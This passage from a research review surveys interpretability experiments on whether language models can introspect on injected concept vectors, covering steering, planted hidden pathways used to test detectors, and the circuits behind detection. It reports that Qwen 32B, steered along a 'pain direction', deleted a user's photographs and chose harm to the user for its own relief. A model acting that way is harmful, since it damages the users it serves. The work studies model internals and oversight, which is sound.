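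In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the concept vectors for Gemma 3 27B had an average length of 4,664 in 5,376 dimensions, and the usual strength was 4, so a typical injection added a vector about 18,700 long. To judge whether that is large, we would also need to know how much activations naturally vary along each vector's direction and have some idea of which later units respond to it.

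Worse output can be a sign that steering has moved activations away from natural ones. *Why Steering Works* varied the strength of steering in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It measured the models' preference for completions that express a concept over completions that express its opposite, and also *utility*, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the two valid completions together. Preference rose in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no steering and declined as the strength grew, with garbled text as the extreme case. The paper attributes the decline to drift away from the manifold, and its equations fit the curves well, but any disruption that grew with strength would produce a similar decline. A coherent answer also does not show that the computation behind it was natural.

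### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues divide departures from natural activations by their effect on the rest of the network. A departure is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the experimenter has added a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the extra vector makes no difference. The same idea applies to everything after the intervention: a change belongs to the *behavioural null-space* if it leaves the output unchanged for all the activations under study. A layer might, for example, use only the sign of some coordinate. Changing that coordinate from 0.2 to 3 could give a combination that no natural input has, but the sign would stay the same and so would the behaviour.

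A vector that changes a model's report cannot lie entirely in the null-space, but part of it can. That part may account for most of the distance between the steered and natural activations, in which case a large distance is not evidence against the experiment.

A departure is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway. In Grant and colleagues' toy network, for example, a normally inactive third unit changed the label of one of the two B inputs to A. They suggest moving the steered activation back to the nearest point between natural A activations. When they did, the third unit became inactive and the label returned to B, which they take as confirmation that the departure had caused the change. But the arithmetic shows that this repair also cancels the label change in the other B input, which came through the first unit, as it can for real A inputs. The nearest point is the average of the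 two natural A activations, which the network does not label as A.

A pathway need not involve a silent unit. Grant and colleagues give a second example, which they think unlikely in this exact form in real models, in which a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. The output flips even though h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. Each coordinate still has a value it takes on natural inputs, so checking their ranges one by one wouldn't reveal that the combination is new.

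An intervention can also do nothing in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant* change. They extend the toy network so that it chooses among three labels and receives a context value c. The B input that activated the third unit gets label A when c is below 0.75 and label C when c is above 0.75, but no natural input gets label C for any c below 1. An experimenter who tested the intervention only at values of c below 0.75 would miss the problem.

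Injection tests have the same problem. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions would not detect a pathway that influences the answer only when the prompt asks about injected thoughts. Researchers can't test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions depart from natural activations outside the null-space and testing the effect in several contexts.

The researchers also tried to prevent the departures by training the alignment that DAS uses so that each altered activation comes close to an average of natural activations with the same values of the relevant variables. In a small synthetic network, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and the alignment then worked better on classes outside its training data. The researchers note that a smaller departure lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule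 them out. The method also needs natural examples of the target state, which are easy to collect for a thought of dust but may not exist for an "injected thought" that has nothing to do with the text.

### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so there are no known cases on which to test a detector. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it switched the model to the other answer.

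A planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value that u·x reached on any benchmark prompt, so the unit output exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers did not change. An intervention that pushed the activity past b would set the unit off, and the unit would then push towards one answer or the other. Each configuration had 24 such units. Half used directions in which natural activity varies a lot, so that an intervention could reach them by going too far in a natural direction. The rest used directions in which natural activity hardly varies.

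The pathways came in four families. In the first, the planted units were new and wrote directly towards an answer. In the second, they drove one of the model's existing neurons, and in the third, they spread the same drive over 64 neurons. The fourth spread it over 128 neurons and clipped each to its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural, as in the example with four coordinates.

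Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off and repeat every intervention. If an intervention succeeded with the pathways on but failed with them off, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, DAS and mean-difference vectors at strengths of up to 5.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, where chance is 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a local approximation of the manifold both scored below chance for every model and family, between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.32 to 0.73 on the pronoun task. Grant and colleagues proposed a different check, which adds the off-manifold part of an intervention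 to natural activations and measures how much the output changes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across both tasks.

Scores below 0.5 mean that interventions using the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than those using the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking shift, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, choosing the weakest injection that still produces a report does not protect against hidden pathways and may even favour them.

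Their own detector, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, looks at what happens after the intervention. It works as follows:

1. Run natural prompts that lead to a given answer, and record the range of every later neuron.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer it produces.
3. Run it again while clamping every later neuron to its natural range for that answer, one layer after another.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical natural preference.

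Clamping should change little if the intervention works through activity that natural runs also show, but the preference should shrink or reverse if the intervention depends on activity outside the natural ranges. A departure in the null-space scores zero because it never reaches the later neurons. In a small synthetic network, a distance threshold that caught 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones, while the clamping test flagged none of the harmless ones.

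In the language models, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the three families that push individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, since they planted exactly what the test detects. On the in-range family, which is the fair test, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that moves each layer's activity onto a local approximation of natural activity before clamping it scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the grammar task in Qwen, but only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. Liu and Chen leave the in-range case as an open problem. Small differences between these scores deserve little weight, because running one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed some of them by as much as 0.21.

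The risk depends partly on how an experimenter finds a direction. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task, using a model that already contained planted pathways of the first three families, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. The training rewards any direction that produces the right answer, and the planted pathways were easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%, with slightly fewer successes.

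Concept vectors are less of a concern because they come from averages, not from such a search. But researchers choose the layer and strength that give the most reports, which is a mild search of the same kind. Overshooting alone also caused problems. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, where it could not have learned to exploit planted pathways, and applied the resulting directions at up to four times their usual size. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on the pronoun task still relied mainly on pathways of the first three families.

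### Unmodified models, and reports about the self

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often hidden pathways occur in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the same models with nothing planted. They counted an intervention as suspect if activity outside the natural ranges contributed more to the preference for the answer than the size of a typical natural preference. Among successful standard interventions, at most 0.8% were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. For mean-difference patching, the method most similar to concept injection, at most 0.2% were suspect.

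The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which Liu and Chen kept from using the main directions that carry the answer. When it intervened at the last token in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the grammar task were suspect (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another). Liu and Chen can only call these cases candidates because there was no planted pathway to turn off. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to the clamp.

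The low rates for standard interventions are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons outside their ranges. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught between 80% and 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. The check would therefore miss nearly all pathways that depend on unnatural combinations, even if they were common in ordinary models. It also examines only one type of neuron at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens.

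These tasks differ greatly from introspection tests. Choosing between "is" and "are", or "he" and "she", involves two answers that the model gives all the time, and the mean-difference vector moves it from one familiar case to the other. In concept injection, a concept unrelated to the prompt is added at many tokens, and the model is asked for a report it would otherwise hardly ever give. Introspection tests also mostly use chat models, but Liu and Chen made only a small preliminary comparison with an instruction-tuned model. They gave it plain text to complete, without a chat format, and 1 of 599 successes was suspect.

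No published study appears to have applied a downstream clamping test to a model's reports about itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* addresses a related problem by comparing introspective and factual questions, but this comparison, like Lindsey's control, can detect only a pathway that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general.

Clamping would be harder here because it needs natural runs that give the same answer. Liu and Chen could collect plenty of natural runs ending in "she", but Lindsey's production models gave no false alarms, so there are no natural runs of "yes" to take the ranges from. The odd prompts that Singh and colleagues used might provide some, since they led open-weight models with unaltered activations to claim an injection. An experimenter could record the later neurons during those false claims, inject a concept, and clamp the neurons to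 the recorded ranges.

If the model still said "yes", the injection would probably be working through activity that text alone can set off, though the clamp could miss an unnatural combination. If the "yes" disappeared, the report would depend on activity that those prompts do not produce, unless the clamp had disrupted the answer. The method would cover only the "yes" or "no", because it scores a choice between two fixed answers. Testing how the model comes to name the concept would also require natural runs for each concept.

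## Whether models report the content of an injected state or only a disturbance

When a model reports an injected thought, it claims to have detected something and names the concept. Different computations may produce the claim and the name. If the claim depends on the injected state being odd, we can learn very little from it about the model's ordinary beliefs and goals, which usually fit the text that produced them. If the model names the concept by reading the content of the state, it might also be able to read natural states this way.

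### Odd prompts and altered activations

Singh and colleagues added prompt-only trials to Lindsey's normal and injected ones to distinguish a model that detects altered activations from one that notices anything unusual. In these "gaslight" trials, the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" or "The answer to everything is sushi". The 32 concepts included football, justice and Zurich. The researchers used instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested.

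On injected trials, they added the steering vector at the tokens of the closing question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" In most of the models they did not steer the answer as well, because doing so made it unintelligible. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, where they also steered the answer because steering the prompt alone had no effect. They searched over layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model detected injections best.

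They asked the question in two versions. In the two-choice version, they told the model that the experimenter would either alter its hidden state or do nothing. In the three-choice version, they told it that a third of the trials involved an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked it which kind of trial it was in. The table shows how often two of the models claimed an injection in the two-choice version.

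| Kind of trial | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0% |
| Injected | 10.9% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 48.5% | 3.8% |

Like Claude in Lindsey's experiments, Gemma detected some injections and raised no false alarms on normal trials. But it reported an injection more than four times as often on odd prompts as on real injections. Qwen 2.5 72B nearly always answered that nothing had happened, so we can learn little from its results. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected injections in the two-choice version. With three choices, no model that had passed the two-choice test could reliably tell an injection from an odd prompt, and Gemma's answers on both kinds of trial were no better than chance.

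The gap in Gemma is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues tested the same model with a different prompt, different concepts and their own choice of layer, and the model detected about 39% of injections. The 10.9% is an average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across concepts, so a few concepts must account for most of the detections.

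I would put more weight on the three-choice result. With only two choices, a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi can't report having read this, and "injection" is arguably the closer answer. A third choice lets the model report it, but recognising the odd prompts then doesn't require introspection, because the manipulation is in the text. The models failed to use information available to any reader of the prompt, so part of the failure may lie in following the instructions. Singh and colleagues also note that some models just seemed to prefer one of the options.

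Singh and colleagues think it very likely that some prompt will always produce activations similar to those under steering. If so, no model could be expected to tell the two apart every time. They say their results leave open whether models have some introspective ability. Passing the test would not have settled this for them either, because they require something close to Lindsey's metacognitive representation. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it as one.

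The evidence they would accept includes a feature that generalises across the relevant kinds of abnormal processing and that later computation uses, for example to hedge an answer. By that standard, confusing injections with odd prompts is only a partial failure. It counts against the idea that a model can tell when someone has altered its activations, but a general monitor for abnormal processing should respond to both.

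Not every oddity in a prompt makes models claim to detect an injected thought, though. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with a concept word, so that it appeared to have answered the experimenter's explanation with "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, neither Qwen3 235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever claimed to detect a thought. This may be because these models are much larger than the ones Singh and colleagues used, or because a stray noun resembles an injected thought less than an order to think about sushi does. Giving both kinds of prompt to the same model would help decide between these explanations.

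### A general shift towards "yes"

A duller explanation is that steering makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is the log odds of "yes" over "no". Suppose an injection adds the same amount c for every question q:

log odds(yes | q, injected) = log odds(yes | q) + c

In a hypothetical case, the log odds of a "yes" are −5 for the question about injected thoughts and −12 for a question about arithmetic, and the injection adds c = 5 to both. The chance of a "yes" then rises from 0.7% to 50% for the first question but stays below 0.1% for the second. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions could miss such a shift, so a good control has to compare the logits as well as the answers.

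In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami and colleagues conclude that shifts of this kind can fully explain apparent success in yes-or-no tests. Macar and colleagues describe a similar result by Victor Godet, who found that steering Mistral 22B moved the logits about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the introspective question.

The explanation fits the larger models less well. Lederman and Mahowald used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer, to track the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) through the network. In trials where the model had received an injection but answered "no", the ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, before later layers brought it down again. For plain questions whose answer is obviously no, injection lowered the ratio, whereas a uniform shift would have moved it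 in the same direction in both cases.

Qwen3 still has a bias toward answering "yes" that depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked whether another model had received an injection, it said yes at many layers as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it rarely said yes about another model, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The introspective question drew more "yes" answers than any of these, so the bias doesn't explain all of them. But it might explain a good part of the "yes" rate for that question, which averaged 53.9% at that layer across all strengths.

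Macar and colleagues also tested whether a model says "yes" only to bring up the concept. One of their prompts rewards the model for detecting an injection but penalises it for mentioning any concept. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

### Why the wrong guess is so often "apple"

Both models that Lederman and Mahowald tested detected injections much more often than they identified the injected concept. The researchers injected 821 concepts at a range of layers and strengths, in 61,575 trials with Qwen and 26,272 with Llama. Qwen claimed an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%.

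When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts injected on those trials. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the content would produce near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Defaulting to a common, concrete, pleasant noun looks more like guessing.

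One weakness in the argument is that their grader was told to be "extremely lenient" about what counts as correct. It will have accepted some near misses, leaving mainly unrelated guesses among the wrong answers. It's also unclear why the models guess "apple". The word could be a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but Llama gives it 0.01% and prefers "Cloud".

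Three further experiments avoid the problem by comparing how detection and naming change under different conditions. The first is the one in which the model appears to have said "Bread." When the stray word matched the injected concept, naming improved more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gains were from 6.1% to 23.8% in naming and from 22.7% to 34.1% in detection. A model that detects a disturbance but can't identify its content can still use clues in the text, which here contained the answer.

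In the second experiment, the researchers stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the answer. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply when the injection was in the middle or late layers, which suggests that those mentions had come from the ordinary effect of steering during the answer. Mentions did not fall significantly for injections at the earlier layers, where steering during the prompt was enough to bring the concept into the answer.

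The third experiment looked at timing. Qwen often settled on "yes" at the first token. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at the earliest of the four layers tested, and after about 43 when it was at the latest. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model quickly guesses "apple" unless the steering has had time to push it towards the right word. They compare this with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the details afterwards.

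### The circuit behind the "yes"

Macar and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma 3 27B to find out how it detects injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and divided them into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it usually missed.

The simplest detector would be a single direction d that leads to a "yes" whenever its dot product with the injected vector, d·v, exceeds some positive threshold t. The researchers tested this by injecting the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its reverse, B − A. Such a detector could respond to at most one of them, because d·(A − B) and d·(B − A) have opposite signs. Yet both vectors triggered detection for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detectable concepts.

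A detector that responded to both ends of one axis would also pass that test, but a second experiment makes this unlikely. The researchers took the direction that best separated the averages of detectable and undetectable concepts, and swapped only that component between the two groups. Detection of the detectable concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they swapped everything except that component, it fell nearly as far, to 44.4%. The signal is therefore spread over many directions, and a few concept vectors that happen to point towards "yes" can't explain it.

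To trace the computation, they used *transcoders*, separate networks that approximate part of a layer by a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The process has three steps:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the layers just after the injection. The researchers call these *evidence carriers*, and each responds more strongly as the injection grows.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller set of *gate* features, found from layer 45 onwards.
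3. The gates normally promote the answer "No". Once they are quiet enough, the model can answer "Yes".

The researchers then reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied only these gates' values from injected runs into normal runs, the model claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most promote "Yes" had no such effect, which is further evidence against a general push towards "yes".

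Naming the injected concept depends on the gates much less than detecting the injection does. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim of detection and let the model supply the concept. Resetting the gates reduced naming success only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best when they injected the vector in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards the late layers. These results agree with the split between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald found in behaviour, although the two abilities overlap in some layers.

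Some of the circuit's evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others are general, such as those for interjections and informal transitions. They all converge on the same gates, so little information may remain at that point except how much evidence there is. In that sense detection ignores content, but content still affects whether the evidence is sufficient. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, and it tended to do better with concepts whose vectors point strongly towards a word it could say. The detection rate for one set of concepts is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, even among single nouns.

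### Where the injection was, and which concept it was

A model that has to say where an injection occurred can't succeed through a general bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues altered one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model did far better than chance at this and at comparing the strengths of injections, but only when the injections were in early layers. The researchers propose that attention needs several layers after the injection to carry the signal from the altered sentence to the answer, and a late injection leaves too few. Although the study explains away yes-or-no detection, it finds that a small model has some access to the location and strength of a change. Godet also found above-chance performance when he replaced the yes-or-no question.

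*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* had models find the altered token among ten. The visible text stayed the same while the altered position changed, so the models couldn't have worked out the answer by reading. With random vectors they scored below chance, which is puzzling because a model that didn't register such a vector at all should score about 10%. If the low score is not a fluke, the random vectors affected the answer but drove it away from the right token. Either way, the mechanism responds to a vector's direction without the model having to name anything.

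The best evidence that content gets through comes from *Latent Introspection*, in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped the injection before asking the question. They measured the *mutual information* between the injected concept C and the concept R that the model picked out:

I(C; R) = Σ P(c, r) · log₂( P(c, r) ÷ (P(c) · P(r)) )

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is zero if the choice doesn't depend on the concept, for example if the model always says "apple". One bit is enough, on average, to halve the number of candidates. The measured value was 0.61 bits with a basic prompt and 1.05 bits with a better one, so the answers carried some information about content, but far too little to pick one concept out of a long list.

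Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effect of the injection persists but dispute that the model recognises it. A transformer stores the results of processing earlier tokens and draws on them as it writes. An injection of "dust" alters those stored results and could make "dust" a likelier answer, just as a paragraph about dust would. The answer would then not depend on the model representing "dust" as the content of a thought. To test whether the model recognises the injected concept or is merely more likely to say it, one could ask the model to choose a concept at random and compare the information in that choice with the information in its introspective answer.

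### Which of these abilities could work on a natural state

The question in a detection test, "Do you detect an injected thought?", has no direct counterpart for natural states. If a model is representing dust because it has just read about dust, the correct answer is no, so even a perfect detector would not report the natural state.

Nobody trained Gemma on injections, so the circuit must nevertheless do something on ordinary text. Many of the gate features are active just before or within negative answers to questions, so they probably help the model to say "no" by default. As in Lindsey's tests, this default seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection on 42.3% of normal trials and no more often on injected ones. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has been released at each stage of its training, the ability to tell injected trials from normal ones first appeared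 after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Macar and colleagues repeated that stage with different data and found that the ability did not require any particular subject matter.

The circuit could plausibly hold back a "yes" until earlier layers supply enough evidence for it. Features for interjections and abrupt transitions would naturally be part of that evidence, since people use those words when something unexpected happens. The circuit might also respond to a word that doesn't belong in the model's own answer, a contradiction in a document, or an instruction hidden in a web page, but probably not to a belief that fits the conversation or a goal that the model is steadily pursuing. This is a guess about function based on the features' typical contexts, and Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism extends to other kinds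 of introspection.

The guess could be tested by giving Gemma 3 27B, the same model Singh and colleagues used, their odd prompts and recording the gates on trials where it reports an injection. If the gates' activity drops, text alone can operate the circuit, and the circuit is a general detector of the unexpected. If the gates stay active, the odd prompts must produce the "yes" by some other route, and the confusion between the two conditions would be weaker evidence of what the circuit responds to.

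Localisation is more likely to carry over to natural states, at least in part. Comparing how strongly something is represented at different places doesn't require any of the representations to be abnormal, and natural states also vary in strength. But every test so far has had one altered place among unaltered ones, so the models may only be detecting which place is abnormal. In a fairer test, the model would identify which of several ordinary passages had the strongest representation of some concept, and a reader wouldn't be able to tell the answer from the words.

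Naming is the ability most likely to work on natural states, because it seems to need little more than the usual process by which a representation leads to a word. But that process hardly counts as introspection. A model with a strong representation of dust tends to say "dust" whether or not anyone asks what it is thinking about, as in Lindsey's example of the model that says "love". Its answer would be accurate and would depend on the state, so it would be useful to someone who wants to know which concept the model is representing most strongly. It would be much less useful for finding a goal that the model has learned not to mention, because the representation of that goal would not make the model more likely to name it.

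## Whether reporting learned on induced states carries over

Induced states can also serve as training data, because the experimenter knows the correct answer on every injection trial. A researcher can inject hundreds of vectors, label each one, and fine-tune the model to give the label when asked. It is harder to find out whether the model has become better at reading its own states in general or has only learned to recognise the training vectors.

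After training a model to report induced states, researchers can test how far the training transfers. They can give the model a new task with the same kind of injection, inject new concepts, or induce the state in a new way. They can also ask about a natural state without altering the activations. A model that passes the first three tests may still fail the last.

### Injected pain in untrained models

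Emilio Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* measured what models report without training and what training adds. It used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open-weight models. To find it, they averaged the activations for descriptions of pain and subtracted the average for matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. They then removed the main directions in which the matched descriptions differed from one another.

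Ferrara states the dose as

ρ = ‖c·v‖ ÷ h̄

where c·v is the vector he adds and h̄ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer. He used doses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and 0.6 is about what the earlier work used. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, a dose of 0.6 turns the activation by 31 degrees and makes it 17% longer, while a dose of 1.5 turns it by 56 degrees and makes it 80% longer. The scale allows comparison across models, but it doesn't take account of how much activations naturally vary along the pain direction.

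In each trial, Ferrara added the vector at every token while the model read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, the model reported whether anything had changed and chose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The vector stayed on the task and the answer but was not added to the question or the report.

Sham runs followed the same steps with no vector, which gave the false-alarm rate. Ferrara also injected random vectors, in case the model noticed only that something had disrupted its output. Two vectors of the same length can disrupt the output by different amounts, so he matched the disruption itself. He measured it by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with steering (P) and without (Q):

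JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q·log(Q ÷ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. For each model and dose, he rescaled three random vectors until their average divergence was within 3% of the pain direction's.

The most important comparison is the text-only control. Steering changes the model's answer to the task, and the model might infer from its own odd wording that something is wrong. Ferrara therefore gave the model the same transcript, including the altered answer, but removed the vector. A report is evidence that the model used its internal state only if it is right with the vector and wrong without it.

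He ran 120 tasks under three wordings of the question on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) that removes their learned denial of having feelings. In total, he collected 88,200 reports.

The untrained models almost never named the pain. In the 7B and 8B models, the rate was zero in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In the other one, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen 32B named it in none of 2,880 trials. A very weak ability is still possible, since no successes in 120 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to

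1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

The vector's effect had not faded by the time of the report. A probe at the last token before the answer separated pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes, where chance is 50%) of 98% to 100%. The same kind of probe scored 58% to 77% on the text-only transcripts.

The pain direction also changed what the models did. Ferrara offered Qwen 32B one button that deletes the user's photographs and another that turns on a desk lamp. The model never chose deletion in sham runs, but it did so in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under sadness and 23% under a random direction. The difference between pain and sadness disappeared when a switch that does nothing replaced the lamp button, with both directions leading to deletion in 56% of trials. In a related task that offered relief from pain in exchange for harming the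 user, the model made 373 harmful choices under the pain direction and never named pain afterward.

A model may be able to report a state only while it is in that state. Ferrara tested this by keeping the vector on during the question and the report. At a dose of 0.6, pain appeared in no more than 1.9% of reports in any configuration. At 1.5, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but the same steered model also found pain 38.3% of the time when it judged the tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Llama was reporting its own state.

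### No access, or an unfamiliar state

These failures may mean that the models have no access to the state, even though a probe can find it. To test whether the state was present but not reaching the answer, Ferrara added the pain direction at the token from which the model produces its answer, at seven depths. Guessing among the eleven options would pick "pain" about 5 times in 60, and neither Llama nor Qwen 7B did better than that in any setting. When he injected "ocean" during the task, Llama became about nine times as likely to choose the ocean option, partly because its altered answer talked about the ocean. Adding the pain direction barely changed the probability of "pain".

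Alternatively, the models may be able to report a natural state of this kind but not recognise the injected one, since no ordinary text adds the same large vector at every token. The label "pain" may also be wrong. When steered models completed the phrase "I feel:", none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. Under the pain direction at a dose of 0.6, 9 of 10 completions were about guilt, shame and worthlessness. A model that read this state perfectly might not call it pain, and Ferrara's list had no option for feeling worthless. But a wrong label better explains why the models didn't name the state than why they didn't say that anything had changed.

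The size of the injected direction alone can't explain why pain went unreported. Ferrara gave the joy, calm, ocean and music directions the same length as the pain direction, and each had a detectable effect in Qwen. At the highest dose, the option for the injected state gained more probability than any other in 15% to 55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. Pain also went unreported at the lowest dose, just as it did at higher ones.

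If the model has no access to the injected state, it should also miss a natural state along the same direction, but if the injected state is merely unfamiliar, the model might report a natural one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model is never in a natural pain state during the trials. Ordinary text moves activations along the pain direction, and first-person descriptions of pain move them about twice as far as third-person ones. A researcher could measure that movement and limit the injection to the same size, which would at least keep the injection from being too large.

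### What default prompting hides

A model might also have access to a state and still answer "nothing" out of habit. Post-training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues tested whether this hides an ability to detect injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they removed the direction on which refusals largely depend from the activations of Gemma 3 27B:

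h′ = h − (h·r)·r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models gave similar results.

False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. A "yes" is about nine times as likely with an injection as without one, so when half the trials contain an injection, about nine in ten "yes" answers are right. At the same rates, only about one "yes" in twelve would be right for a state that occurs in one conversation in 100.

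Macar and colleagues had more success with a *bias vector*, a single learned vector they added inside one layer on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma would either report an injected thought about the right word or say there was none. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7, still with no false alarms.

The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether there is an injection or which concept it contains. The model has to detect and identify the injection with the weights it already had. This makes the result better evidence for a hidden ability than the success of a trained adapter, which changes how the layers process their input and might build a new ability. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to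 report. They also warn that better reports of injections may not predict reliable reports of other internal states, such as deception.

Making a model more willing to say "yes" does not by itself make it better at detecting injected states. In *Latent Introspection*, the document about access to earlier states greatly improved detection. A poetic document led the model to give "yes" a probability of 47% with no injection, and injecting a concept lowered that figure. Ferrara saw something similar with the adapter that removes the denial of feelings. When asked about an injected pattern, Qwen 7B with this adapter reported one "with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including the sham runs.

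Ferrara's models may still be suppressing reports of pain. None of his prompts explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, and he did not remove the refusal direction. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identifies components that causally influence whether a model reports an intervention, so a model can have the information without reporting it. Running the pain test with the explanatory document, a bias vector or refusal ablation would show whether suppression explains the missing reports.

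### What a small adapter learns

Ferrara next trained adapters to report the injected states. He replaced the model's answer to each task with the one it had written without steering, so the text was identical in every condition and the label could be inferred only from the activations. After training on 80 tasks, the adapter reported the correct condition on 100% of 40 new tasks in all three 7B and 8B configurations. It did as well under a first-person wording not used in training. On the same transcripts, the models without the adapter never named pain, sadness or fear. Qwen 32B also learned the task but made a few errors on random vectors under the new wording.

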